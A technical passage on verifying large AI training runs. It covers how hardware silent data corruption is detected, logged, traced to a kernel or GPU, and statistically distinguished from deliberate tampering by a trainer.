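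Even a confirmed report does not prove a hardware fault. The software bug that wrote outside its assigned memory also passed the confirmation step, because the recomputed values differed.

### Checks built into the chip

Google has moved some of this checking into hardware. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms in Ironwood, the company's 2025 training chip. The matrix unit contains a self-test engine that runs test patterns at the factory, during trials of new machines in the data center, and later during operation. The vector unit, which handles operations such as normalization, repeats randomly chosen operations from real workloads when parts of it would otherwise be idle.

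The vector unit repeats the work of its odd-numbered lanes on its even-numbered ones. Because a different circuit does the second computation, the check exposes a lasting fault even if the fault produces the same error every time. Google reports no slowdown and says this mechanism has repeatedly found defective chips that all other screening had missed, but does not say how many. The chip relies on test patterns to check matrix multiplication. Experience with GPUs suggests that these will miss faults that only particular training data trigger.

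| Method | Published cost | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.86% slowdown with sampling, 1.6% to 2.4% without | those in unprotected parts of the model |
| Weight hashes (Poolside) | not published | those that enter the averaged gradient |
| Step replay (*Gemini 2.5*) | 0.25% of steps repeated | those that leave the metrics normal |
| *TrainSDC* | 1.65% to 6.76% slowdown | many small errors and those in the backward pass |
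| Vector-unit replay (Jouppi and colleagues) | no slowdown | those in matrix multiplication |

### Which errors a rollback removes

Detecting an error helps the verifier only if the trainer also corrects it. The trainer can keep the error out of the weights by repeating the step before updating them. If the update has already happened, the trainer has to roll back to an earlier checkpoint and train again from there. Either way, the next committed checkpoint is clean as long as the trainer has removed the faulty chip and any restored checkpoint was clean.

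Detection speed matters because the trainer may commit a corrupted checkpoint before detecting the error. If errors occur at random times, the chance of this is the detection delay divided by the segment length, up to 100%. With a five-minute delay, the chance is 8% for hour-long segments and 50% for ten-minute segments. Short segments reduce the verifier's work, but they leave the trainer less time to catch an error before committing it. With a delay of several hours, as in Google's earlier runs, the trainer would commit corrupted checkpoints at either segment length.

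A trainer can avoid this by publishing each commitment only after a fixed waiting period, such as an hour. A dishonest trainer learns nothing useful during the wait, as long as the verifier draws segments only after the trainer has committed the whole run.

Some trainers may find an error and keep the affected weights. After Poolside isolated its faulty machine, training "continued through a short correction period". The company does not say whether it first returned to an earlier checkpoint. If it did not, the model may have recovered fully, but a replay of the affected segments would still fail.

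The same is true of protection meant only to preserve the model's quality. In the *TrainSDC* experiments, the protected runs ended with almost the same loss as fault-free ones, but their weights differed by 0.02% to 0.15%, so a bit-for-bit replay would reject them. Part of the difference could be numerical noise, but errors that the system missed or only weakened would also leave one.

### How a rollback should appear in the record

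A rollback means the trainer computed some steps twice and discarded the first results. In the example below, a step takes ten seconds and the trainer commits a checkpoint every hour (360 steps).

| Time since start (hours:minutes) | Event | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 41:00 | Step 14,760 | Commitment 41 |
| 42:00 | Step 15,120 | Commitment 42 |
| 42:20 | Alarm at step 15,240 | Fault report naming the GPU and kernel |
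| 42:25 | Trainer replaces the GPU and restores checkpoint 41 | Removal of the GPU, and a list of the 480 discarded steps |
| 43:25 | Step 15,120 again | Commitment 42b, which replaces 42 |

The trainer returns to checkpoint 41 because the GPU may have made an earlier error that nobody noticed. Repeating the hour also tests checkpoint 42. If the new checkpoint, 42b, has the same hash as 42, then 42 was correct. If the hashes differ and training is deterministic, something went wrong before the commitment.

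Without these entries, the verifier would see two different checkpoints for the same step and 85 minutes of cluster time with no declared output. On 100,000 GPUs, the discarded steps alone amount to 133,000 GPU-hours. A trainer could have spent that time on secret training, so an agreement that limits such training has to account for it. The trainer should keep the starting checkpoint and batch list of each discarded stretch and commit its final weights too. A verifier can then replay discarded stretches like any others. If the fault was genuine, the replay should match up to the step where it occurred.

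Hardware faults will explain only a small part of the discarded work. *Gemini 2.5* states that about 4.5% of computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model, 18 times the share that Google repeated because of suspected SDC. The record should give the reason for each rollback, because a trainer who attributed them all to hardware faults would be claiming implausibly many defects.

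A restart can also change how training continues. The trainer may skip the batches that preceded a loss spike, or continue with fewer chips, as Google's system does automatically when part of the cluster fails. With fewer replicas, the chips may add up gradients in a different order, so the verifier needs to know which configuration was used at each step. Such changes are easy to overlook when recovery is automatic. At Poolside, the software replaces failed workers and resumes from the latest checkpoint without human involvement, so it also has to record these changes.

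### What to log when a fault occurs

Meta notes that tracing silent corruption back to a specific device requires costly monitoring. It becomes harder still after the run, when the operator has moved, restarted or returned the chip. The trainer should therefore log the following at the time of each alarm:

- the serial number of the chip and its position in the cluster
- the training step, the layer and the kernel, including the software version
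- fingerprints of the kernel's inputs, of the suspicious output and of the recomputed output
- the position and size of the wrong values, if the check provides them
- when the trainer removed the chip, which tests it then failed or passed, and whether it returned to service
- the checkpoints and steps that the trainer discarded.

A chip's position in the cluster is not enough to identify it, because another chip may take that position after a restart. Serial numbers also make it possible to trace hardware across runs. Poolside's faulty machine had worked on earlier models, and a verifier checking one of those models would want to know which segments the machine had computed.

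Some software already writes parts of this log. AEGIS stores the name of the computation and the affected rows and columns with each suspicious result. NVIDIA's rerun tool ends a job with exit code 16 if it needs a restart to identify the cause, and with code 17 if a result has failed validation. These codes remain in the job's history and can explain a restart. Poolside's records link every checkpoint to the run, code and data that produced it.

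The trainer needs a continuous record of which chip did which part of the work, and preferably some fingerprints from normal operation, because a log that starts with the alarm does not help with faults that the trainer missed. Storing one 16-byte fingerprint per GPU per step for 100,000 GPUs over 90 days of ten-second steps takes only about 1.2 terabytes.

XOR fingerprints work for detecting accidental changes but not forgery, because anyone can construct different data with the same fingerprint. The trainer should therefore include a cryptographic hash of the whole log in each checkpoint commitment, so that any later change to the log can be detected.

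### Why an early fault report is worth more

A fault report is more credible if the trainer commits to it before the verifier draws the segments to replay, because the trainer doesn't yet know which segments will need an explanation.

Suppose a dishonest trainer fabricates a tenth of the 2,160 hourly segments in the example run, or 216, and plans to blame hardware faults. If the trainer must report faults before the verifier draws segments to replay, it would have to report them in all 216 to be safe. The published rates imply only 61 to 111 incidents in the whole run, so the excess would look suspicious before the verifier had replayed anything. If the trainer may explain mismatches after the draw, it needs excuses only for the fabricated segments that are drawn, on average one in every ten draws. It can also choose a chip, a kernel and a story to fit each mismatch.

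An early report doesn't prove that a fault occurred, because a trainer who tampered with only two or three segments could report a fault in each without exceeding the normal rate. But the trainer would have to commit to the details in advance, and the verifier could test them by replaying those segments and examining the chips. An honest trainer would also usually repair a fault after finding it, so a trainer who reports an error early but leaves it in the weights should explain why.

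The lack of an early report is much weaker evidence, because honest trainers cannot report faults they did not notice. It counts against the trainer only if the trainer's own checks should have caught that kind of error.

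## Tracing a mismatch to its first wrong value

A mismatch in a replayed segment shows only that two computations diverged somewhere between two checkpoints. In the example run on 100,000 GPUs, the divergence could be at any operation in 100,000 GPU-hours of work. The verifier should start with the explanations that are easiest to check, first ruling out differences in software and then repeating the replay on other machines, before searching for the operation where the results first differ.

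ByteDance's system for handling failed training jobs, which Wan and colleagues describe, follows a similar order. It first runs diagnostics, then restarts the job, then undoes recent code changes, and replays the job only if it still fails. In 19 large jobs, 1.23% of failures reached replay. The total includes crashes with clear error messages, so silent mismatches will need replay far more often.

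### Differences in software

Healthy GPUs can reach different weights from the same data because the order of additions affects rounding. Zheng and colleagues measured three causes of a changed order at ByteDance:

- Kernel choice: in a "scatter add" routine, many threads add values to the same memory locations, and the results varied slightly from run to run.
- Network layout: after a network card fails or a link slows down, the communication library may combine gradients in a different order. The same job produced different loss curves on different network layouts.
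- Cluster size: the training software divides the work differently and picks different kernels for different numbers of GPUs. Changing a healthy job from 128 to 64 GPUs moved the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

A verifier with a smaller cluster than the trainer's therefore cannot simply run the job on fewer GPUs and compare the results. The replay has to keep the original order of every sum. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs so that anyone can repeat a training step on a single device. Their replay program processes each GPU's share of the batch in turn and adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did.

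The verifier also has to match the trainer's settings. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested which settings matter when a finished language model processes text. Results agreed bit for bit when the following were the same:

- the GPU model
- the versions of the software libraries
- the number format and kernel variant
- the number of GPUs that share each layer
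- the batch size.

The only real randomness came from atomic additions, in which threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they arrive. Two A100 cards from different cloud providers gave identical results, so a verifier can replay on different GPUs of the same model as the trainer's. Training adds a backward pass and the exchange of gradients, so a training replay must account for at least everything on this list.

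The verifier can test its general setup by replaying the neighboring segments. If the replays match exactly, that setup is probably right, and any software cause must be specific to the disputed segment. The trainer may have restarted the job there with a different setting, or a network card may have failed. Trainers can catch such changes by repeating a few steps after each restart and comparing the new hashes with the old ones, as Donaghy and colleagues did whenever their run stopped.

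Software bugs are harder to rule out because they can affect a single segment on healthy hardware. One common kind is an illegal memory access, in which a program reads or writes outside its assigned memory. In a month of large jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues traced 41 of 62 such errors to users' code.

### What deterministic training costs

The trainer has to make the original run deterministic, because nobody can recover the order of its additions afterwards. ByteDance fixes the choice of kernels, the order of additions and the communication pattern throughout production training. Zheng and colleagues report that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

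Other measurements of the overhead of determinism are higher. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a system in which a trainer proves that it followed the declared procedure without revealing the model. They measured the overhead on a model with seven billion weights and found that it rose with the length of the training texts.

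| Training setup | Cost |
|---|---|
| ByteDance production (Zheng and colleagues) | under 0.01% |
| 8 GPUs, texts of 2,048 tokens (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 1.6% |
| 8 GPUs, texts of 4,096 tokens (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 3.9% |
| 8 GPUs, texts of 8,192 tokens (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 8.2% |
| 48 GPUs, same bits on other types of processor (Donaghy and colleagues) | about 5 times slower |

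Most of the slowdown in the middle rows comes from the backward pass of attention. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention lowers throughput by up to 37.9%, and that better scheduling makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster. ByteDance wrote some of its own deterministic kernels, which may explain part of its advantage.

Deterministic settings can also slow training more when several GPUs split each layer, because the GPUs must exchange and add up partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the deterministic settings for this exchange reduced its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose a custom routine to avoid the loss but have not built it.

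The method in the last row of the table makes results reproducible across different hardware. Deterministic training gives the same bits on the same model of GPU, while the software that Donaghy and colleagues use also gives the same bits on other GPUs and on ordinary CPUs. A verifier who has the trainer's model of GPU doesn't need this extra reproducibility for a normal replay, but it helps when both sides might share a hardware flaw.

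### Repeating the replay on other machines

Once the software matches, the verifier has to find out which of the two results is wrong. At equal fault rates, a full-scale replay is as likely to contain an error as the original computation (3% to 5% for an hourly segment of the example run).

The trainer's own fault detection changes these odds. If the trainer catches and undoes 90% of its incidents while the verifier catches none, ten out of eleven accidental mismatches come from the verifier's chips. The verifier should therefore screen its machines before a replay. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance run one training step of a small reference model on each machine, using fixed input, and remove any machine whose output differs. A test this short can miss a GPU that fails only occasionally.

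A second replay on different machines usually shows whether the original run or the first replay was wrong. In the table below, each letter stands for one set of final weights.

| Trainer's commitment | First replay | Second replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | The first replay was wrong, and the commitment is correct. |
| A | B | B | The commitment does not follow from the declared procedure. |
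| A | B | C | At least two results are wrong, or the computation is not deterministic. |

Two matching results are strong evidence because independent faults would almost never produce the same wrong weights down to the last bit. In the example, if neither side detects any of its faults, all three results will differ in about 4% to 8% of accidental mismatches, and the verifier will need a fourth run. If the results keep changing from run to run, a software bug or a nondeterministic kernel is more likely than a series of hardware faults.

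The majority can be wrong when the two replays share an error. The simplest cause is a defective GPU used in both, which the verifier can avoid by running them on entirely different machines. A software bug is harder to avoid. If restoring a checkpoint changes the optimizer settings, as it did at Poolside, both replays could produce the same wrong value and outvote a correct commitment from a run that never restarted.

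A design flaw in the verifier's GPU model could also cause a mismatch if the trainer used a different GPU model. If both used the flawed model, the replay would match and nobody would notice the error.

The verifier can guard against a design flaw by recomputing the disputed part on another type of processor. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts the intermediate results of several NVIDIA GPU models bit for bit. Emulating a whole segment would take far too long, but emulating a single operation is feasible.

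The verifier can also save computation by finding where the mismatch began before repeating anything. If the trainer logged a hash of the weights after every ten-second step, the verifier can compare those hashes with the ones from the first replay. It then repeats only the first step that differs, which takes 278 GPU-hours instead of 100,000. The chance of a new hardware error during such a short repeat is about 0.01%.

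### Searching a cluster with one owner

A company that owns the whole cluster can rearrange its machines to find the faulty one. Wan and colleagues do this with a two-way replay, which they illustrate with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23:

1. They divide the machines into six groups of four neighbors (0–3, 4–7 and so on) and replay a smaller version of the job on every group. The error appears in the group 12–15.
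2. They regroup the machines by the remainder after division by six and replay the job again. The error now appears in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19.
3. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups, so they remove it.

The method always takes two rounds because all groups run at the same time. It works only if exactly one machine is faulty and the fault appears in both rounds. A machine that fails in 10% of replays would fail in both rounds only 1% of the time. The smaller job also has fewer layers than the original, so it may lack the inputs that trigger the fault.

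Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to avoid this last problem. It replays the original model from a saved checkpoint with the original data, and searches in two phases.

In the first phase, SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves, each containing complete copies of the model, and gives both halves the same data. Large models often run as a pipeline, in which one set of GPUs computes the first few layers and passes the results to the next set. SDCHunter hashes these results and compares the hashes from the two halves. A difference narrows the search to one group of machines. If the halves disagree and there is no majority, a third copy on spare machines shows which half is wrong. The engineers then remove the suspected group and resume training.

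In the second phase, SDCHunter replays the problematic step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one. It compares the intermediate results layer by layer until it finds the first result that differs, then identifies the kernel that produced it and the GPU that ran the kernel. This happens offline, so the training job does not have to wait.

The system works in two phases because detailed hashing is too slow to use on the whole cluster:

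| Where the hashes are taken | Extra time | What they locate |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges between GPUs | 4.3% | the GPU |
| Every layer | 36.6% | the GPU and, in part, the kernel |
| Every kernel | 683.9% | the GPU, the kernel and the wrong result |

In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, SDCHunter slowed training by 1.1% to 3.9%. The first phase needed fewer than 100 steps in production, and training resumed within an hour after the suspicious group was isolated. Identifying the GPU took less than another hour, whereas offline debugging used to take several days.

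SDCHunter detected all 40 confirmed defective GPUs in ByteDance's production records, but it had itself identified those GPUs, so this result is little evidence of how many others it missed. The test with injected faults is more informative. SDCHunter detected 91% of the faults, on average three steps after they occurred, while monitoring the loss detected 16%, after an average of 127 steps. A verifier who starts searching at a loss spike may therefore start more than a hundred steps after the fault.

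### Searching between two parties who distrust each other

A verifier usually can't rearrange the trainer's cluster, and the trainer may not trust the verifier's results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for cases where two parties have run the same training job and reached different results. A referee with little computing power decides which result to accept by finding the first operation on which they disagree.

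The search for the first disagreeing step works like this for an hourly segment of 360 steps:

1. Each party keeps 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, one every 18 steps, and sends their hashes to the referee.
2. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ. Suppose they agree after step 216 but not after step 234.
3. Both parties recompute these 18 steps and send a hash for each one.
4. The referee finds the first step that differs, for example step 221.

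Each party recomputes 5% of the segment. With more checkpoints they would recompute less but store more. For a model with eight billion weights, 20 copies of the weights take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 copies take a few terabytes.

The search then continues inside step 221. A training step consists of a fixed sequence of operations, from the forward pass to the update of the optimizer. For each operation, both parties prepare a record that contains:

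- the operation and its settings
- the earlier operations that supply its inputs and the later ones that use its outputs
- a hash of every input
- a hash of every output.

A checkpoint's hash comes from a Merkle tree built from these records, so neither party can change its account of the step afterwards. The referee finds the first record on which the parties differ. If the operation itself differs, the referee looks up the right one in the declared model. If an input differs, the referee asks each party to prove that its version comes from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation. If only the output differs, the referee recomputes that one operation. Recomputing it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and the referee can split a large operation into smaller parts.

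The procedure always accepts a correct result if at least one party has one. If both are wrong, the referee still accepts one of them. Arun and colleagues call the losing party dishonest, but the procedure only shows that that party's output was wrong, and a trainer with a defective chip would lose in the same way.

The three methods rest on different assumptions:

| | Two-way replay | SDCHunter | Verde |
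|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | all machines | all machines | both parties' hashes and the inputs of one operation |
| Main assumption | one faulty machine that errs in both rounds | at least one healthy copy of the model | at least one correct result and identical bits on healthy hardware |
| What it finds | a machine | a GPU and a kernel | an operation and the party that got it wrong |

Verde may not pinpoint an occasional hardware fault, because its search requires both parties to reproduce their own results. If an honest trainer recomputes steps 217 to 234 and the fault does not recur, the trainer gets the verifier's results instead of the ones it committed to. This shows that the commitment was wrong, but the search can't narrow down the fault's location within those 18 steps. To do that, the trainer must have recorded the hashes during the original run.

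### From a segment to a single kernel

Suppose the trainer in the example uses 1,000 replicas of a model with 100 layers, and each replica runs on 100 GPUs. For each step, the trainer has stored:

- a hash of the weights and the optimizer state after the step
- the list of training data that each replica processed
- a hash of each replica's gradient before averaging
- hashes of the results of every layer and every kernel
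- the kernel versions, the state of the random-number generators and the order of communication
- the serial number of the GPU that did each part of the work.

The verifier replays one segment and gets a different end hash. The neighboring segments match, and so do the declared settings. The search then proceeds as follows:

| Level | What the verifier compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 360 hashes of the weights and optimizer state | The first 220 match, and step 221 differs. |
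| Replica | 1,000 gradient hashes from step 221 | Only replica 618 differs. |
| Layer | the results of replica 618's layers, in order | Layer 36 matches, and layer 37 differs. |
| Kernel | the results of the kernels in layer 37, in order | A matrix multiplication has matching inputs but a different output. |
| GPU | the record of which GPU did which work | One serial number is left. |

At each level, only the first difference matters. The gradient hashes must be taken before averaging, because averaging spreads the error to all replicas. From the second level on, the verifier only has to recompute replica 618's part of one step, which takes about 0.3 GPU-hours. It can easily repeat this on several machines and also check the final matrix multiplication on a CPU.

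If the hash after step 221 differs but the one after step 222 matches, the weights were probably correct at both steps. In that case, the error occurred when the trainer computed or stored the hash, and the verifier does not need to search further.

The hashes take up little space. At 32 bytes per hash and six hashes per layer in each replica, the layer hashes total about 19 megabytes per step, or 15 terabytes over 90 days of ten-second steps. Saving the weights after every step would take far more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that 100 copies of a model with 405 billion weights would fill 81 terabytes.

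Computing the hashes is the greater difficulty, and estimates of how much it slows training vary widely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a slowdown of 0.5% to 1.5% from an optimized version that computes six hashes per layer on the GPU alongside its other work. ByteDance measured 36.6% for hashing at every layer. Donaghy and colleagues hashed only the state of each step, including the data and gradients, which took about six seconds per step, or 21% of the running time on 48 GPUs. It took this long mainly because they moved the data to the CPU first, and they expect hashing on the GPU to remove nearly all of the overhead.

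Recording every kernel throughout a run is unrealistic, since ByteDance measured an overhead of 683.9%. A trainer could record a small sample of steps this way, but most faults would fall outside the sample. The search will therefore often end at a layer, with several kernels as possible sources. It can go further if the trainer's own checks flagged an error and identified the kernel, or if the same GPU produces the error again in a later test. Even with complete records, the search cannot locate an error within a combined kernel such as FlashAttention.

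The verifier needs the wrong output, not just its hash, to compare the errors with those of known defective chips, so the trainer should save that output whenever its own checks raise an alarm.

A trainer can't avoid the search by inventing records. The trainer and the checker agree on the state at the start of the segment and disagree at the end, so there must be a first operation where they agree on the inputs but not the output. Recomputing it shows whose output is wrong. But a dishonest trainer can choose where that operation appears, for example by following the declared procedure up to layer 37 and altering a single result there. The records would then look the same as if a defective chip had made the error, so the checker can't distinguish tampering from a hardware fault by location alone.

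## Judging whether a wrong value came from a faulty chip or a dishonest trainer

Once the verifier has traced the mismatch to one kernel and ruled out software and its own hardware as the cause, the remaining explanations are that a GPU in the trainer's cluster failed or that the trainer changed the result on purpose. The best evidence for a fault is seeing the suspect GPU make the same kind of error again. The other tests mostly just make one explanation more likely than the other, and some mismatches will remain unexplained.

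### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If a GPU failed | If the trainer changed the result | Basis for the prediction about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the step on the named GPU | the error returns, though perhaps rarely | no error, unless the trainer named a GPU it knew to be defective | measured |
| Count the GPUs involved | repeated mismatches come from a few GPUs | the mismatches can come from any GPUs | measured |
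| Map the wrong elements | they often follow the chip's layout | they can be anywhere, including in a copied pattern | measured on one GPU and in a simulation |
| Read the GPU's other records | often alarms at other times | usually no alarms | partly measured |
| Look for a purpose | the change helps nobody, except by chance | the change benefits the trainer | inference |
| Check the rest of the segment | everything else matches | other steps may differ too | inference |

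The predictions about dishonest trainers are all inferences, because nobody has published an experiment in which someone altered a training run and disguised the change as a hardware fault.

Tracing mismatches to individual GPUs gives useful evidence only when several come from the same GPU. If ten independent incidents fell at random on 100,000 GPUs, the chance that any two shared a GPU would be about 0.05%, so even two mismatches on one GPU suggest a defect. A single mismatch on a GPU is not a sign of dishonesty. Lei and colleagues detected 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in the AEGIS deployment, so at least eight of those GPUs had only one detected incident.

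### Where the wrong elements are

Wrong elements that form a regular grid are unlikely to have fallen at random. If five wrong elements fell at random, the chance that all five had the same position within their blocks of 16 would be (1/16)⁴, about 1 in 65,000. But a trainer who knows the GPU's layout could choose positions that match it.

A trainer who imitates the layout of errors from one faulty execution unit can alter only the part of the matrix which that unit computes. The faulty unit that Lei and colleagues traced was number 94, so the chip probably has about a hundred units or more, each computing roughly 1% of a large matrix.

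The type of wrong value should also fit the circuit the trainer blames. In the simulation by Tung and colleagues, faults in control circuits mostly left zeros, while faults in arithmetic circuits and data buffers mostly produced ordinary numbers with flipped bits. A trainer who blames an arithmetic circuit is therefore less convincing if the output contains large blocks of zeros. The verifier shouldn't reject the explanation on this basis alone, because the proportions come from simulated faults.

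The lack of a grid pattern in the wrong values is only weak evidence of tampering, because hardware faults can produce other patterns. For example, a wrong average in a normalization kernel can alter a whole row of results.

### The GPU's other records

Often nobody will have logged the fault that caused a mismatch, so the verifier should look for other alarms on the same GPU, before or after the disputed step.

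Of the 21 AEGIS warnings, 11 pointed to GPUs with reproducible faults, and another 6 pointed to a single suspicious GPU. If warnings are generally that reliable, an earlier warning about a GPU raises the chance that it is defective from about one in a thousand to 52%, or to 81% if the suspicious GPU was also defective.

To prevent later edits, the trainer could record alarms in a signed chain of hashes like the one *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses for weight updates. The practical version of that system relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines, and the paper assumes that the trainer cannot modify or imitate that program.

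### Whether the change serves a purpose

A deliberate change should save the trainer work, hide something, or push the model in a direction the trainer wants. Altering one kernel's output saves almost no work, so the judgment depends on whether the resulting change in the weights helps the trainer.

If the verifier suspects the trainer used a particular forbidden dataset, it can compute the gradient for that data and compare its direction with the change in the weights. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a model with eight billion weights would have a cosine similarity of about 0.00001, so a real match should be easy to distinguish from chance.

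However, a fault that erases part of the declared gradient causes a change along that gradient, which can partly match the suspected data because gradients from different texts partly agree. The verifier therefore has to check whether the change fits the suspected data better than the declared data. Nobody has tested this method on hardware faults. A match would be strong evidence of tampering, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence against it, because the verifier has to guess which data to try.

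### Whether the rest of the segment is correct

In the earlier example, the first wrong value appeared at step 221 of a 360-step segment. If the trainer saved the wrong output, the verifier can insert it into the replay at that step and continue. If every later hash then matches through the committed end of the segment, this one output explains the entire mismatch.

Without the saved output, the verifier can restart from the next checkpoint that the trainer kept. If that checkpoint was at step 234, the verifier can confirm the last 126 steps, but steps 221 to 234 remain unconfirmed. Either way, the test would expose a trainer who skipped most of the segment, but not one who altered a single output and did everything else as declared.

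Baker and colleagues list statistical checks that could also help expose a false declaration. One looks for abrupt changes in the weights, but a hardware fault can cause these too. Another tests whether the model has partly memorized the data declared as its most recent. This can reveal that the trainer did not use the declared data, but Liu and Sharma point out that a model can memorize all the declared data and still have been trained on more. They report that such checks are poor at detecting added data.

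Statistics work better against tampering that continues over many steps. SciCheck computes an "effective signal" for each gradient, ḡ²/(ḡ² + σ²), where ḡ is the mean of the gradient's entries and σ is their standard deviation. If a trainer reverses the sign of a random share f of the entries, the mean is multiplied by 1 − 2f. The denominator equals the mean of the squared entries, which doesn't depend on their signs, so the effective signal is multiplied by (1 − 2f)².

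Reversing a tenth of the signs leaves 64% of the effective signal in each affected step. A hardware fault that wiped out the signal in one of 360 steps would lower the segment's average by just 0.3%. Normal statistics do not prove honesty, however, because when a forger reused statistics from genuine training, none of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested could tell the fabricated runs from honest ones.

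### How little a failed reproduction proves

If the suspect GPU has an occurrence rate p, the chance of seeing the error at least once in n replays is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table assumes each replay takes ten seconds. The tester cannot shorten the test by using more GPUs, because only the suspect GPU has the defect.

| Occurrence rate | Error seen within 10 replays | Error seen within 100 replays | Replays for a 95% chance | Time needed |
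|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 | 25 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 0.000001% | almost never | almost never | 300 million | 95 years |

The 2% rate comes from the GPU on which Lei and colleagues saw one of 50 identical training runs go wrong. With only one error, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 11%, so the number of replays needed could be from about 27 to 5,900. The lowest rate in the table is the lowest that Zheng and colleagues report.

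The formula also assumes that the test recreates the workload, temperature and voltage of the original run. If the test doesn't, p may be zero, and more replays won't help.

A clean test should count less against the trainer if more GPUs have such rare faults, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many do. If defective GPUs' occurrence rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100% to 0.000001%, 70% of these GPUs would pass 150 replays and 59% would pass 1,000. But GPUs with higher rates cause more of the mismatches. Weighted by rate, the GPU behind a randomly chosen mismatch would have less than a 1% chance of passing 150 replays.

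The true figure probably lies between 1% and 70%, because trainers tend to notice and remove the GPUs that fail most often. Observations do not narrow this range much. Every incident that AEGIS confirmed recurred on the same GPU, but six of the 20 suspect CPU servers that Vavelidou and colleagues tested never failed again.

### Weighing a single mismatch

Bayes' rule combines the test results with what the verifier believed beforehand. Before any tests, the odds that a mismatch is deliberate rather than accidental are approximately

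(q × s) / h,

where q is the probability that the trainer cheats, s is the share of segments that a cheating trainer alters, and h is the share of segments with an honest fault. For each test, the verifier multiplies these odds by the probability of the result if the trainer cheated, divided by its probability if a GPU failed.

The following inputs are assumptions for illustration:

- A cheating trainer alters 10% of the segments, and honest faults affect 4%.
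- The error recurs in testing for 70% of genuine faults. This is the share of servers that failed again in the CPU tests.
- The error recurs in 1% of cases where the trainer cheated and blamed a GPU.
- The wrong elements form a regular pattern in 50% of genuine faults and 5% of deliberate changes.

Each cell after the first column gives the probability that the mismatch is deliberate.

| Prior probability that the trainer cheats | Before testing the GPU | Error recurs | Error does not recur | Error does not recur and no regular pattern |
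|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.04% | 8% | 14% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.4% | 45% | 61% |
| 50% | 56% | 2% | 80% | 89% |

With a prior of 10%, the starting odds are (0.1 × 0.1) / 0.04 = 0.25, a probability of 20%. If the error does not recur, the verifier multiplies these odds by 0.99/0.30, or 3.3, and gets 0.825, a probability of 45%.

A clean test can therefore leave one verifier fairly sure that the trainer is honest and another fairly sure that it is dishonest. Two rival states are unlikely to agree on the prior, so a rule that depends on this calculation would invite disputes. A recurring error is much more persuasive, as even a verifier who began with a 50% probability of dishonesty ends up at 2%.

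That result assumes that dishonest trainers rarely name a really defective GPU. If half of them did, a recurring error would lower the 20% only to 15%. The verifier should therefore also check that the repeated error resembles the disputed one in kernel, number format and positions.

When a trainer catches more of its own hardware faults, fewer honest mismatches remain, so a mismatch is more likely to be deliberate. If the trainer catches 90% of its faults, h falls from 4% to 0.4%, and a prior of 10% gives a 71% chance that the mismatch is deliberate, before anyone tests the GPU.

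The figures in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that the two tests are independent. But a fault that rarely recurs may also be less likely to leave a clear pattern, and if so, the true figures are lower.

### Testing the number of mismatches

The total number of mismatches can be informative even if the verifier can't explain each one. In the example run on 100,000 GPUs, 100 replays of hourly segments produce three to five accidental mismatches on average. If the faults are independent and the average is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k mismatches as

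e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!.

The table adds up these probabilities for an honest trainer. The last two columns show the same totals for a trainer who deliberately alters some segments and has accidental faults in 5% of the others.

| Mismatches in 100 replays | Honest trainer, 3 expected | Honest trainer, 5 expected | 2% of segments altered | 10% of segments altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 8% | 38% | 70% | 99.8% |
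| 8 or more | 1% | 13% | 39% | 98% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 3% | 15% | 93% |
| 12 or more | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% | 80% |

A limit of nine mismatches would wrongly fail 3% of honest trainers at the higher fault rate. It would catch 93% of trainers who altered a tenth of their segments but only 15% of those who altered a fiftieth.

The test depends on an accurate estimate of how many hardware errors to expect. Baker and colleagues, writing about running finished models, call hardware errors "very rare" and cite rates of one to thirty per billion device-hours from studies of memory errors. But the training incidents at Meta and ByteDance amount to roughly 290 to 510 per billion GPU-hours.

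A verifier who used even the highest of the memory rates would expect 0.3 mismatches in 100 replays. They would therefore give three mismatches a probability of only 0.4%, although three is a normal result for an honest trainer at the Llama 3 rate.

### How one defective GPU breaks the test

The Poisson calculation fails when one GPU causes many of the mismatches. Suppose an honest trainer has the usual 5% of affected segments plus the GPU from the earlier example, whose error every ten hours affects about 9.5% of the hourly segments. The expected total rises to 14, and the trainer exceeds the limit of nine in 91% of cases. A trainer who altered a tenth of the run exceeds it in 93%, so the total is not enough to tell the two apart.

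Clustering causes problems even if the average across all trainers stays at five mismatches. Suppose all accidental mismatches came from GPUs like this one, with about one such GPU for every two trainers. About 59% of honest trainers would have none of these GPUs and show no mismatches, but 25% would have ten or more mismatches, so the share of honest trainers failing the limit would be 25% instead of 3%.

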